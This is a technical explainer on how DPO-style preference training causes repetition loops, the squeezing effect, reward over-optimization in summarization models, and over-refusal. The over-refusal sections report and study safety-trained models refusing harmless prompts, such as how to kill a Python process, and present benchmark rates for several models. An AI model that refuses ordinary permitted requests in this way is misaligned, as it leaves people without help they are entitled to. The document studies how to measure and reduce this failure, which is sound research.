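*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, July 2024) reports that after DPO training, a model may repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta's engineers observed these faults when the DPO loss included formatting tokens, the special tokens that mark a message's sender and recipient and the end of a turn. They suspected that the faults arose because the same tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so training pushes their probability up and down at once. They masked these tokens, which leaves them in the text but excludes them from the loss. They also added a loss term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response, partly to keep the formatting intact. The report gives no rates for either fault.

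The hypothesis makes more sense for the token that ends a turn than for tokens at the start of a response. At the start, both responses have the same context, so a shared token cancels out of the loss, as the shared "I cannot" did in the refusal data. The end token follows different text in each response, so DPO raises its probability after the chosen text and lowers it after the rejected text. Either change can spill over to the other context if the hidden embeddings are similar. The model keeps writing when it should stop if the decrease dominates, and stops too early if the increase does.

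### The squeezing effect

The text the model writes instead depends on where the lost probability goes. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that when training lowers the probability of an unlikely token, most of that probability moves to the token that was already most likely. They called this the squeezing effect.

It follows from the softmax function. Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, and suppose one training step of size $s$ lowers the log-probability of token $y$. The scores change as follows:

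$$z_y\to z_y-s(1-p_y),\qquad z_i\to z_i+s\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

Lowering one token's probability raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gets the largest increase. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, a step of size 5 that lowers the last one raises the first three scores by 3, 1.5 and 0.45 and reduces the last by 4.95. Exponentiating the new scores and normalizing them gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

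| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After lowering D | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| After lowering A instead | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

Penalizing token D raises the probability of token A by 0.29, although D's probability was only 0.01. Nearly all of the gain comes from B and C, which were not penalized. Penalizing A instead moves most of its probability to B, the next most likely token, and leaves C almost unchanged.

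A step of 5 is large, but splitting it up makes the concentration worse. A hundred steps of 0.05, with the probabilities recalculated each time, would take A to about 0.98. For a small step, the change in another token's log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta\log p_i\approx s\Big(p_i+p_y-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the penalized token exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. In the example that sum is 0.46, so A (0.61) gains, while B (0.31) and C (0.10) do not. The sum is larger when the distribution is sharply peaked, and a very unlikely penalized token adds almost nothing to $p_i+p_y$. Squeezing is therefore strongest when a confident model is penalized for a token it would almost never have generated.

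Ren and Sutherland proved that the penalized token always loses probability and the most likely other token always gains. They used a simple 50-class classifier to illustrate how the other probabilities change. When all the classes were about equally likely, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the others. When the model favored a handful of classes, penalizing a class with a probability of about 0.00001 made the top class gain and every other class lose, including the other favored classes.

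DPO does little to avoid such penalties. Its weight on each pair depends only on the margin, so at the start of training a rejected response that the model would almost never produce gets the same weight as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to the insufficiently restrained gradient on "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely, rather than to preference optimization as such.

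Squeezing can act only after the two responses diverge, because the terms $s\,p_i$ come from the softmax total, which cancels out of the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected tokens follow identical text. It therefore can't explain the one-word experiments in the previous section. Ren and Sutherland acknowledged the cancellation and left the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

### Confidence during SFT and DPO

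To test whether real language models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their training sets were 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the chosen response, the rejected response, and several others that the model never trained on for that prompt.

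| Response to a training prompt | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | rises throughout | may rise at first, then falls |
| Rejected | rises slightly, then falls | falls faster than the chosen response |
| Rephrasing of the chosen response | rises slightly, then falls | falls faster than the chosen response |
| Chosen response to a different training prompt | rises, but more slowly | falls |
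| Words of the chosen response in random order | falls throughout | falls |

SFT on one response also makes similar text more likely, which explains why the probabilities of other responses rise early in training. Later, they fall as probability shifts to the chosen response. The increased probability of answers to other prompts may cause hallucination, because the model could answer one question with material from another.

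In the DPO runs, all these responses became less likely, so other responses must have gained probability. To find where it went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from -113 to -63 over eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the chosen response made during SFT, from -130 to -90. If the response had 100 tokens, the most likely token's typical probability would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

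Longer SFT before DPO made the probability of the other responses fall faster. This fits the theory, since longer SFT sharpens the model's predictions and leaves the rejected responses less likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), later extended the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores.

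### Sequences made of one repeated token

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) derived repetition directly from the DPO loss, but for a far simpler bag-of-words model, in which a token's probability doesn't depend on the tokens before it. When the two responses have the same length, each DPO step raises a token's score in proportion to how many more times it appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Training eventually concentrates probability on sequences that contain only the token with the largest difference.

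Suppose the vocabulary has five words, all equally likely at first, and DPO trains the model to prefer "the food was great" over "the food was bad". The words "the", "food" and "was" appear equally often in both sentences, so their scores never change. Training raises the score of "great" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The table uses $\beta=0.1$.

| Change in the scores of "great" and "bad" | P(the food was great) | P(great great great great) | DPO loss |
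|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.69 |
| +3 and -3 | 0.00007 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| +5 and -5 | 0.0000003 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The loss keeps falling while the probability of the chosen sentence drops to nearly zero. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly this happens but not the final result. Fisch and colleagues also found that the probability of the chosen response falls faster when the two responses are similar, so a single stopping point can be too late for similar pairs and too early for distinct ones.

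Unlike a bag-of-words model, a real language model can take into account that it has just written "great". The proof therefore shows that the DPO loss doesn't itself prevent repetition, but not that a model which reads its own context will repeat itself.

### How researchers count repetition

Testing whether real models end up there requires a definition of repetition. One common approach counts $n$-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used four-grams in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. If an output contains $M$ overlapping four-grams, of which $U$ are distinct, its repetition fraction is $1-U/M$. They counted an output as repetitive if this fraction was at least 0.5 and $M$ was at least 8.

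A phrase of five different words written three times has 12 four-grams, only 5 of them distinct. Its fraction of repeated four-grams is 0.58, so it counts as repetition. A sentence of ten different words written twice reaches only 0.41, so it doesn't count. If 200 tokens of varied text are followed by a five-word phrase written 20 times, the fraction is about 0.31, even though a third of the answer is a loop. The measure would therefore miss the repeated endings that Meta described, unless someone applied it separately to the last part of the answer.

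Another way to detect repetition is to count the runs that reach the length limit. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a model that explained banking software and sometimes repeated a line until it ran out of allowed tokens. A job that normally took 28 minutes could take as long as 160. This count catches the most time-consuming failures but misses loops that end by themselves. Someone also has to read the outputs, because a good answer can reach the limit too.

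### Repetition over successive rounds of DPO

Zhao and colleagues trained models to read an activation, the vector of numbers inside a language model after it has processed a text, and reconstruct the text that produced it. After an SFT stage, they ran several rounds of DPO with $\beta=0.1$. In each round, the model wrote eight reconstructions of every text, and an automatic score determined the chosen and rejected ones. The score rewarded reconstructions that kept the original's names and numbers and let another model answer questions about the original.

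The share of repetitive outputs grew sharply:

| Activation taken from | Model writing the text | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | the same model | 0.6% | 16.3% | 28.4% (round 4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5% | 10.8% | 36.6% (round 4) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | the same model | 0.3% | 30.1% | 55.5% (round 4) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.5% | 2.0% | 30.3% (round 5) |

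The models also got better at the task. When Llama reconstructed texts from its own activations, its score on the test questions rose from 0.46 to 0.61 by round 4, while its average output grew from 27 to 49 words. Repetition barely affects this score, because a question-answering model can still find a fact in a text that states it five times. The models also didn't produce the same generic output for every text, since fewer than 1% of outputs were identical to the output for a different text.

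As a control, Zhao and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on only the chosen responses from a single round of pairs with Qwen3-4B. The repetition rate was 0.8% before this training and 0.6% after it, compared with 4.6% after DPO on the full pairs. So training on the chosen responses alone didn't cause the repetition. But it also hardly improved the reconstructions, which suggests that it changed the model much less than DPO did. The repetition after DPO may therefore come from the rejected responses, or simply from the larger change to the model.

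The choice of reward also affected repetition. After one round of DPO, repetition rates ranged from 1.2% to 7.4%, depending on how the score weighted questions against names and numbers. The training method was the same in every case, so the preferences must have contributed to the difference.

### From confident predictions to visible loops

Squeezing could plausibly cause repetition loops. Wang and colleagues describe how each repetition of text in a language model's context makes another more likely. Squeezing raises the probability of continuations the model already favors. If the favored continuation is a phrase the model has just written, the two effects would reinforce each other.

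But Ren and Sutherland didn't measure this. The rise they report, from -113 to -63, is in the model's confidence when it is given the chosen response, not when it generates its own text. A model can become more confident without looping if its most likely continuation is sensible. They said only that squeezing "could be a reasonable explanation" for repeated phrases, and the study they cite for that kind of repetition dates from 2020, three years before DPO.

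"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" tests a way to reduce squeezing, in which penalizing very unlikely text shifts probability onto the likeliest tokens. Before DPO, Qwen1.5-1.8B was trained with SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that DPO would no longer penalize very unlikely text. Confidence in the likeliest tokens then rose less during DPO, and the other responses lost probability more slowly. Two AI judges compared the resulting answers with those of a model whose SFT used only the chosen responses.

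| Passes of DPO | Win rate according to GPT-3.5 | Win rate according to Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training on rejected responses in the SFT stage made the model slightly worse before DPO and better after it, as the theory predicts. The win rates don't show whether the method reduces loops, because Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate responses from the comparison. They reported that such responses were "less common" with their method but gave no count. Their method also doubled the number of responses in the SFT stage, which could account for some of the improvement.

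In their work on successive rounds of training, Zhao and colleagues counted loops but didn't track how confident the model was in its most likely tokens. Their pairs were also on-policy, which should weaken squeezing because the model wrote the rejected responses itself. Meta, too, trained mostly on responses from recent versions of its own models. Squeezing may still occur with such data, since even a sampled response contains some unlikely tokens. Zhao and colleagues also used the latest model as the reference in each round, so $\beta$ never held the model close to its original SFT checkpoint.

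The evidence for squeezing is strong, and DPO clearly increased repetition in the reconstruction task, but it is still an inference that squeezing caused the repetition. A direct test would measure squeezing and repetition at every checkpoint of the same run, using a fall in entropy (how spread out the predictions are) to show the sharpening. It would then check whether an intervention that reduces squeezing also reduces the number of loops.

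### Using DPO to reduce repetition

DPO can also remove loops if the rejected responses contain them. Wang and colleagues collected prompts on which their banking-software model looped and wrote variants that also made it loop. For each prompt, they paired a correct answer with one that repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. They then ran DPO for three passes through the data, separately for each of three tasks.

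| Task | Test cases | Looping before DPO | Looping after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Listing the methods that a program calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Writing code for a flowchart | 28 | 45% | 0% |

These are small tests of one company's model, and the 2% figure can't come from a single run through the 25 test cases, since one case is 4%. The reductions are still too large to be noise. Training on rejected answers with only two repetitions achieved most of the improvement, though 5% to 8% of test answers still looped. Eight repetitions worked as well as sixteen.

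This result is compatible with the squeezing effect. The model was already prone to these loops, so the penalty fell on likely text, as in the softmax example, where lowering token A moved its probability to B. The chosen answer also showed the model how to continue correctly. But Wang and colleagues reported no log-probabilities that would confirm this explanation. They also didn't try SFT on the correct answers alone, which might have stopped some of the loops without any rejected responses.

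Changing the decoding method also stopped the loops without retraining. The model normally used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so can't leave a loop once repetition becomes the most likely choice. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations instead. With five candidates and a setting that ended the search once five answers were complete, none of 20 runs looped, compared with 77% of 22 runs under greedy decoding. Without that setting, 60% of runs still looped. A penalty on words that had already appeared also worked, but only for the business rules. Because decoding alone can reduce the rate from 77% to zero, a comparison of repetition before and after preference training is meaningful only if both models use the same decoding settings.

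## Over-refusal after safety training on preference pairs

A safety-trained model can refuse to explain how to kill a Python process just because the request contains the word "kill", even though the programmer only wants to stop a running program. This over-refusal is the opposite of the failure in which refusal training made two models comply more often, and it comes from a different kind of preference data.

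In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 chat models. Their developers had already trained all four models with SFT and DPO. For each model, the researchers collected unsafe requests it had answered and used its unsafe answers as the rejected responses. Two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, wrote the chosen responses under an instruction not to address the request directly. Each model's dataset held between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, none of which included a helpful answer to a harmless request.

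They checked for over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. It has a main set, OR-Bench-80K, and a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K. They also trained two of the models on much larger datasets, which they built by adding unsafe requests from other sources.

| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts, up to 6,500 pairs | Refusals with 10,000 to 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
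| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | fairly stable | up to 35% on the main set and 70% on the hard set, at 50,000 pairs |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | over 20% on both sets near 4,000 pairs | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | fairly stable | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | fairly stable | stable |

The two large models are reasonably comparable because they are about the same size and were trained with the same learning rate and batch size. Something in how Meta and Alibaba built them must matter, though each model also trained on its own unsafe answers. The two Llama models are harder to compare because the larger one was trained with ten times the learning rate, so its earlier rise in refusals may not come from size alone.

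The refusal rates are also crude, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured them by searching each response for phrases such as "I cannot", "unethical" and "harm reduction". They acknowledge that a model that often opens with "I'm sorry" could look overly cautious even if it goes on to answer. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell sharply at about the same point on an open-ended knowledge test scored by word overlap with reference answers, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Over-refusal could explain this, but so could a more apologetic style, which would reduce the overlap and trigger the phrase search. The model's behavior clearly changed, but some of the 20% may be answers that contain refusal phrases.

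### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

If every training prompt is unsafe, a model that refuses everything can have the same DPO loss as a careful model. Suppose both models have a margin of 4 on a harmful prompt's pair, which gives each a loss of 0.018. Now add a harmless prompt whose chosen response is a helpful answer and whose rejected response is a refusal. The careful model might have a margin of 4 on this pair too, while the model that refuses everything has a margin of -4 and a loss of 4.02.

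Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to the stock refusals in the chosen responses. If the same opening appears in most chosen responses but not in the rejected ones, making it more likely increases the margin on nearly every pair, whatever the prompt asks, so indiscriminate refusal is easy to learn. The "I cannot" in Razin and colleagues' pairs appears in both responses, so it cancels out of the loss. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' dataset was especially uniform because every rewording of a request had the same chosen response. But they didn't train on more varied refusals for comparison, so the role of wording remains a hypothesis.

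More direct evidence that refusals spread between similar prompts comes from SFT rather than DPO. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmless prompts that resembled the toxic ones rose above 20%. Partway through training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

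Their explanation builds on Ren and Sutherland's analysis of how training on one example changes the response to another. Training a refusal on a toxic prompt $x$ changes its probability on another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to their similarity:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\propto K(x',x),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of scores the model gives to every possible first token. $K$ is large when the weight changes that affect one prompt's scores also affect the other's. Lu and colleagues estimated the size of $K$ for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between toxic prompts and their look-alikes was high at the start and stayed high throughout SFT.

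They then tested the explanation by adding a stage before safety training that pushed apart the model's internal activations for toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes. They also tried a simpler remedy, adding look-alikes directly to the SFT data. Both remedies used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a hand-written test of over-refusal.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered after safety SFT | With look-alikes added to SFT | With the separation stage | Safe responses to toxic prompts (safety SFT, separation stage) |
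|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95%, 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93%, 91% |

Separating the prompts reduced over-refusal in all three models with little or no loss of safety, which is good evidence that similarity causes much of the spread. But on general questions, an AI judge preferred the separated versions of the two larger models only about 46% of the time.

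The same reasoning extends to DPO. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses, here a refusal and an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt. Let $g_r$ and $g_a$ be those for a refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt $x'$. One small DPO step changes the model's leaning toward refusing the harmless prompt by approximately

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(\text{answer}\mid x')}\approx C\,\langle g_w-g_l,\;g_r-g_a\rangle$$

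where $C$ is again the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. SFT on refusals has only the $g_w$ part. DPO also pushes down the unsafe answer, and this could lower the probability of helpful answers that begin in a similar way, such as "Here are the steps". DPO therefore has an additional route to over-refusal. However, Lu and colleagues' measurements don't show how much refusal travels along it.

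### Pairs that teach refusal and pairs that teach helpfulness

The technical report on Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, describes using preference training to limit over-refusal. Cohere split its safety data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The second group included factual questions about sensitive topics and harmless requests worded and structured like unsafe ones.

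During the preference stage, the safety model trained on both parts at once with equally weighted losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\text{helpfulness pairs})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{safety examples})$$

Cohere found offline preference tuning "crucial in limiting over-refusal" but less efficient than SFT at making the model safer. In its experiment, the SFT loss reinforced refusals, and the preference loss reinforced helpful answers. This doesn't contradict the results for Llama-3.1-70B, because the preference pairs in that experiment favored refusals.

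The gradients suggest that preference pairs might be well suited to reducing over-refusal. Unlike SFT on a helpful answer, training on a pair that prefers the answer to a refusal directly penalizes the refusal. The DPO and IPO gradients on such a pair also grow if the refusal examples start to make the model rank it wrongly, so the correction strengthens when over-refusal appears.

Cohere reports that IPO and DPO performed similarly, while SLiC gave a worse trade-off between refusing too much and too little. It tested models of 8 billion and 111 billion parameters and found the larger ones more prone to overfitting. That fits the early rise in Llama-3.1-70B's refusals but not the stability of Qwen-2.5-72B, so size is at most part of the explanation. The report gives no figures for these comparisons, so they are useful as experience from a large training project but weak as experimental evidence.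 Cohere also credits the largest improvement in safe and helpful responses to a later polishing stage, which included reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the final model's low over-refusal rate how much the split contributed.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give the opposite advice, recommending against mixing in general preference data. When they replaced 25% to 100% of their unsafe data with it, every mixture made the models less safe. But they judged the mixtures only by how often the models gave unsafe answers, and a model that refused everything would have done best on that measure.

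Their concern is still legitimate, because training on preferences for helpfulness can weaken refusals that a model should keep. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by 7 to 9 percentage points on average. General chat data contains few requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so Cohere's look-alikes, which teach the model where that boundary lies, seem a better choice. But when Lu and colleagues added 250 look-alikes to the SFT data, only one of their three models improved on OR-Bench. SFT may be the wrong way to use such prompts, or 250 may be too few among 21,000 other examples.

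### Pairs that barely differ

The choice of rejected response also matters. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) first used SFT to teach Mistral 7B to reason about safety policies before answering. For DPO, they sampled several responses to each of 3,000 further prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions. They ranked the responses with a safety classifier, then used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. This is a standard way to build preference pairs, but both responses followed the safety policies closely, and their average scores differed little.

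The comparison method produced a clearer contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. The model wrote the chosen response normally, but wrote the rejected one from a prompt with added text that misled its reasoning.

| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral 7B | 76.00% | 98.80% |
| SFT on safety reasoning | 96.00% | 91.84% |
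| SFT, then DPO with misled rejected responses | 97.04% | 80.67% |
| SFT, then DPO with sampled and ranked responses | 100% | 51.82% |

The first three safety figures come from the BeaverTails test set. Kumarage and colleagues don't name the test set for the 100% figure, and they attribute the last row to severe overfitting. One possible reason is that a safety classifier may prefer the more cautious of two safe responses, so DPO would learn caution from thousands of small differences. But a model that had stopped writing coherent text could also score 100% for safety, and Kumarage and colleagues report no general-ability score for that run.

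Pairs of similar responses can therefore push a model in either direction, since Razin and colleagues' pairs made models comply while these made a model refuse. The method with the clearer contrast avoided the worst of the over-refusal, but it still lowered the XSTest score by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the SFT stage before it. Its prompts, too, came only from a dataset of harmful questions.

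### Human-written or self-generated refusals

Developers also have to decide whether people or the model should write the chosen refusals. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares both options for a small language model. The first pairs a human-written refusal from a curated collection with the SFT model's own response. The second uses a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make the SFT model write the refusal itself. The developers adopted the second option.

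Using the model's own refusals as the chosen responses has several advantages. If a person writes the chosen response and the model writes the rejected one, the two differ in style as well as in whether they refuse, and DPO can increase the margin by learning the style. A self-generated refusal removes much of the difference in style. It can also respond to the particular request, whereas a curated collection may repeat the same few sentences. The model already assigns fairly high probability to its own refusals, so training needs to change it less to make them the usual response.

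Self-generation alone doesn't prevent over-refusal. In both of Kumarage and colleagues' DPO runs, the model wrote its own chosen responses, yet it answered only 81% of harmless prompts in one run and 52% in the other. Human involvement can also improve the wording of refusals. Cohere used trained annotators alongside automated labels, had its model rewrite content in many styles, and made sure preferred refusals didn't apologize, because apologies are a common artifact of safety datasets. The most promising combination pairs varied, self-generated refusals with responses that actually comply, and adds harmless prompts for which the helpful answer is preferred. A direct test would train one model on each source of refusals, with the same prompts and rejected responses, and compare refusal rates on harmless prompts.

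### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest and OR-Bench have different weaknesses. Lu and colleagues describe XSTest's 250 harmless prompts as handcrafted and checked by experts. For OR-Bench, a language model generated prompts from toxic words and several other models verified them. This method produces far more prompts, but verification mistakes could leave in some harmful requests that a model should refuse.

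XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a model that refuses 5% of such prompts on average could score anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The test has also become too easy for many models. Command A refused only 1.1% of the prompts, and Cohere considered the test saturated. Cohere added an internal test built from prompts that one of its earlier models had handled poorly, and Command A refused 7.1% of those.

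Partial refusals, in which a model answers part of a request and declines the rest, make published over-refusal rates hard to compare because studies count them differently. Cohere counts each one as a full over-refusal. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a study of how to select preference pairs for safety training, counts it as half. Kumarage and colleagues told their judge model not to count partial answers as full refusals. In Cohere's tests, Google's Gemma 2 9B fully refused 2.8% of XSTest prompts and partially refused 4.0%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 6.8%, 4.8% or 2.8%, depending on the rule.

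The judge also introduces errors. Searching for refusal phrases miscounts apologetic answers as refusals and can miss refusals that are worded unusually. A language model can read the whole response, and Cohere found that such judges agreed closely with humans about refusals, which are much easier to judge than safety. Even a good judge needs a clear rule for partial refusals and responses that change the subject.

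A safety score can't replace any of these measurements because, as *DOG-DPO* explains, a model that refuses more requests of every kind also gives fewer unsafe answers, so its score improves even if it hasn't learned to recognize harm. Cohere's comparison of several models shows how much the score can leave out.

| Model | Safe responses to risky prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on Cohere's internal test |
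|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 6.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5% | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| Command A | 70.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Command R7B | 58.2% | 4.8% | 11.8% |

Gemma 2 9B has the highest safety score in the table, but it refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts in the internal test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7 points lower on safety but refused about a sixth as many harmless prompts. Command R7B had the lowest safety score and the second-highest over-refusal rate on the internal test, although that test is especially hard for Cohere's own models.

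## Degradation outside the training data in summarization models

The main study of how summary quality changes during training is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and found that the quality of the summaries rose and then fell. They call this over-optimization, meaning that the training objective keeps improving while the real quality of the outputs drops.

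People often call this an "out-of-distribution" problem, which can mean that the prompts differ from those in the preference data, that the responses differ from anything in the data even if the prompt is familiar, or that the task is new, as when a summarization model has to hold a conversation. Rafailov and colleagues tested their models on held-out posts from the training dataset, so the prompts were of a familiar kind. Their explanation for the decline concerns new responses.

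### Win rate and KL divergence

Rafailov and colleagues used three Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on the summaries, they trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, for one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model won.

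As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak regularization, the best checkpoint often came after only 25% of the pass. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 updates, the first 150 of which were learning-rate warmup, so some models started getting worse soon after warmup ended. A win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single checkpoint is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared with all three losses. It also appeared when Gemma2-2B was trained on Anthropic-HH with DPO and SLiC.

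A simple curve fits the results:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this formula for ordinary RLHF, with $R$ as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the true reward with the win rate. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the regularization strength. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting height when $d$ is $e$ times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

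The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped relationship, but not this specific formula over others with that shape.

At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, had lower win rates and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower and its win rates declined less. With IPO, the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimization.

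In their 2026 comparison of DPO and SquaredPO, Pipano and colleagues confirmed that a larger model can also decline. They used weak regularization ($\beta=0.01$) and measured the trained Llama-3-8B model's win rate against its starting version.

| Passes over the data | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After four passes, the DPO model lost nearly two-thirds of its comparisons with the starting model. SquaredPO avoided this decline, perhaps partly because it changed the model less, but it never clearly beat the starting model. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune SquaredPO's settings, so better settings might have produced a clear gain.

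### Chosen likelihood, ranking accuracy and length

Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump-shaped pattern when they compared win rates with the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood on held-out pairs. Win rates first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, then worsened once the likelihood fell past a certain point. Some decline is expected after SFT on the chosen responses. Pipano and colleagues found that the decline rarely reverses under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three.

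Ranking accuracy and training loss were less informative. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared within each model size. Training loss did not predict the win rate any better than ranking accuracy did.

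Rafailov and colleagues also tested how strongly the implicit reward depended on length. They sampled summaries $y$ of held-out posts $x$ from each model and fitted a straight line:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and it explained more when strong regularization kept a model near the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features of the data such as length.

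Reliance on length can't fully explain the decline, because the strongly regularized runs relied on it more but over-optimized less. A length penalty also failed to stop over-optimization in the 2.8B model and may have made it worse.

### Why the loss has many minima

The loss allows models to drift toward responses outside the dataset. Let a vector $v$ list $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every possible response to a prompt. Each comparison in the dataset is then a row $q$ with $+1$ for the chosen response, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Its margin is $\beta$ times the product of $q$ and $v$, and the loss depends only on these margins. A dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so many changes to $v$ leave every margin, and therefore the loss, the same.

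The smallest example has three responses and two judges who disagree. One prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the other prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody judges $y_3$. The rows are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, so adding the same amount to the first two entries of $v$ changes neither margin. If $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the average DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

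The minimum is at $m=0$. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability reaches it.

| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (the reference) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.693 | 1.08 |

Rafailov and colleagues give the minima as $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The last row of the table approaches $(0,0,1)$, which puts all the probability on a response that never appeared in the data.

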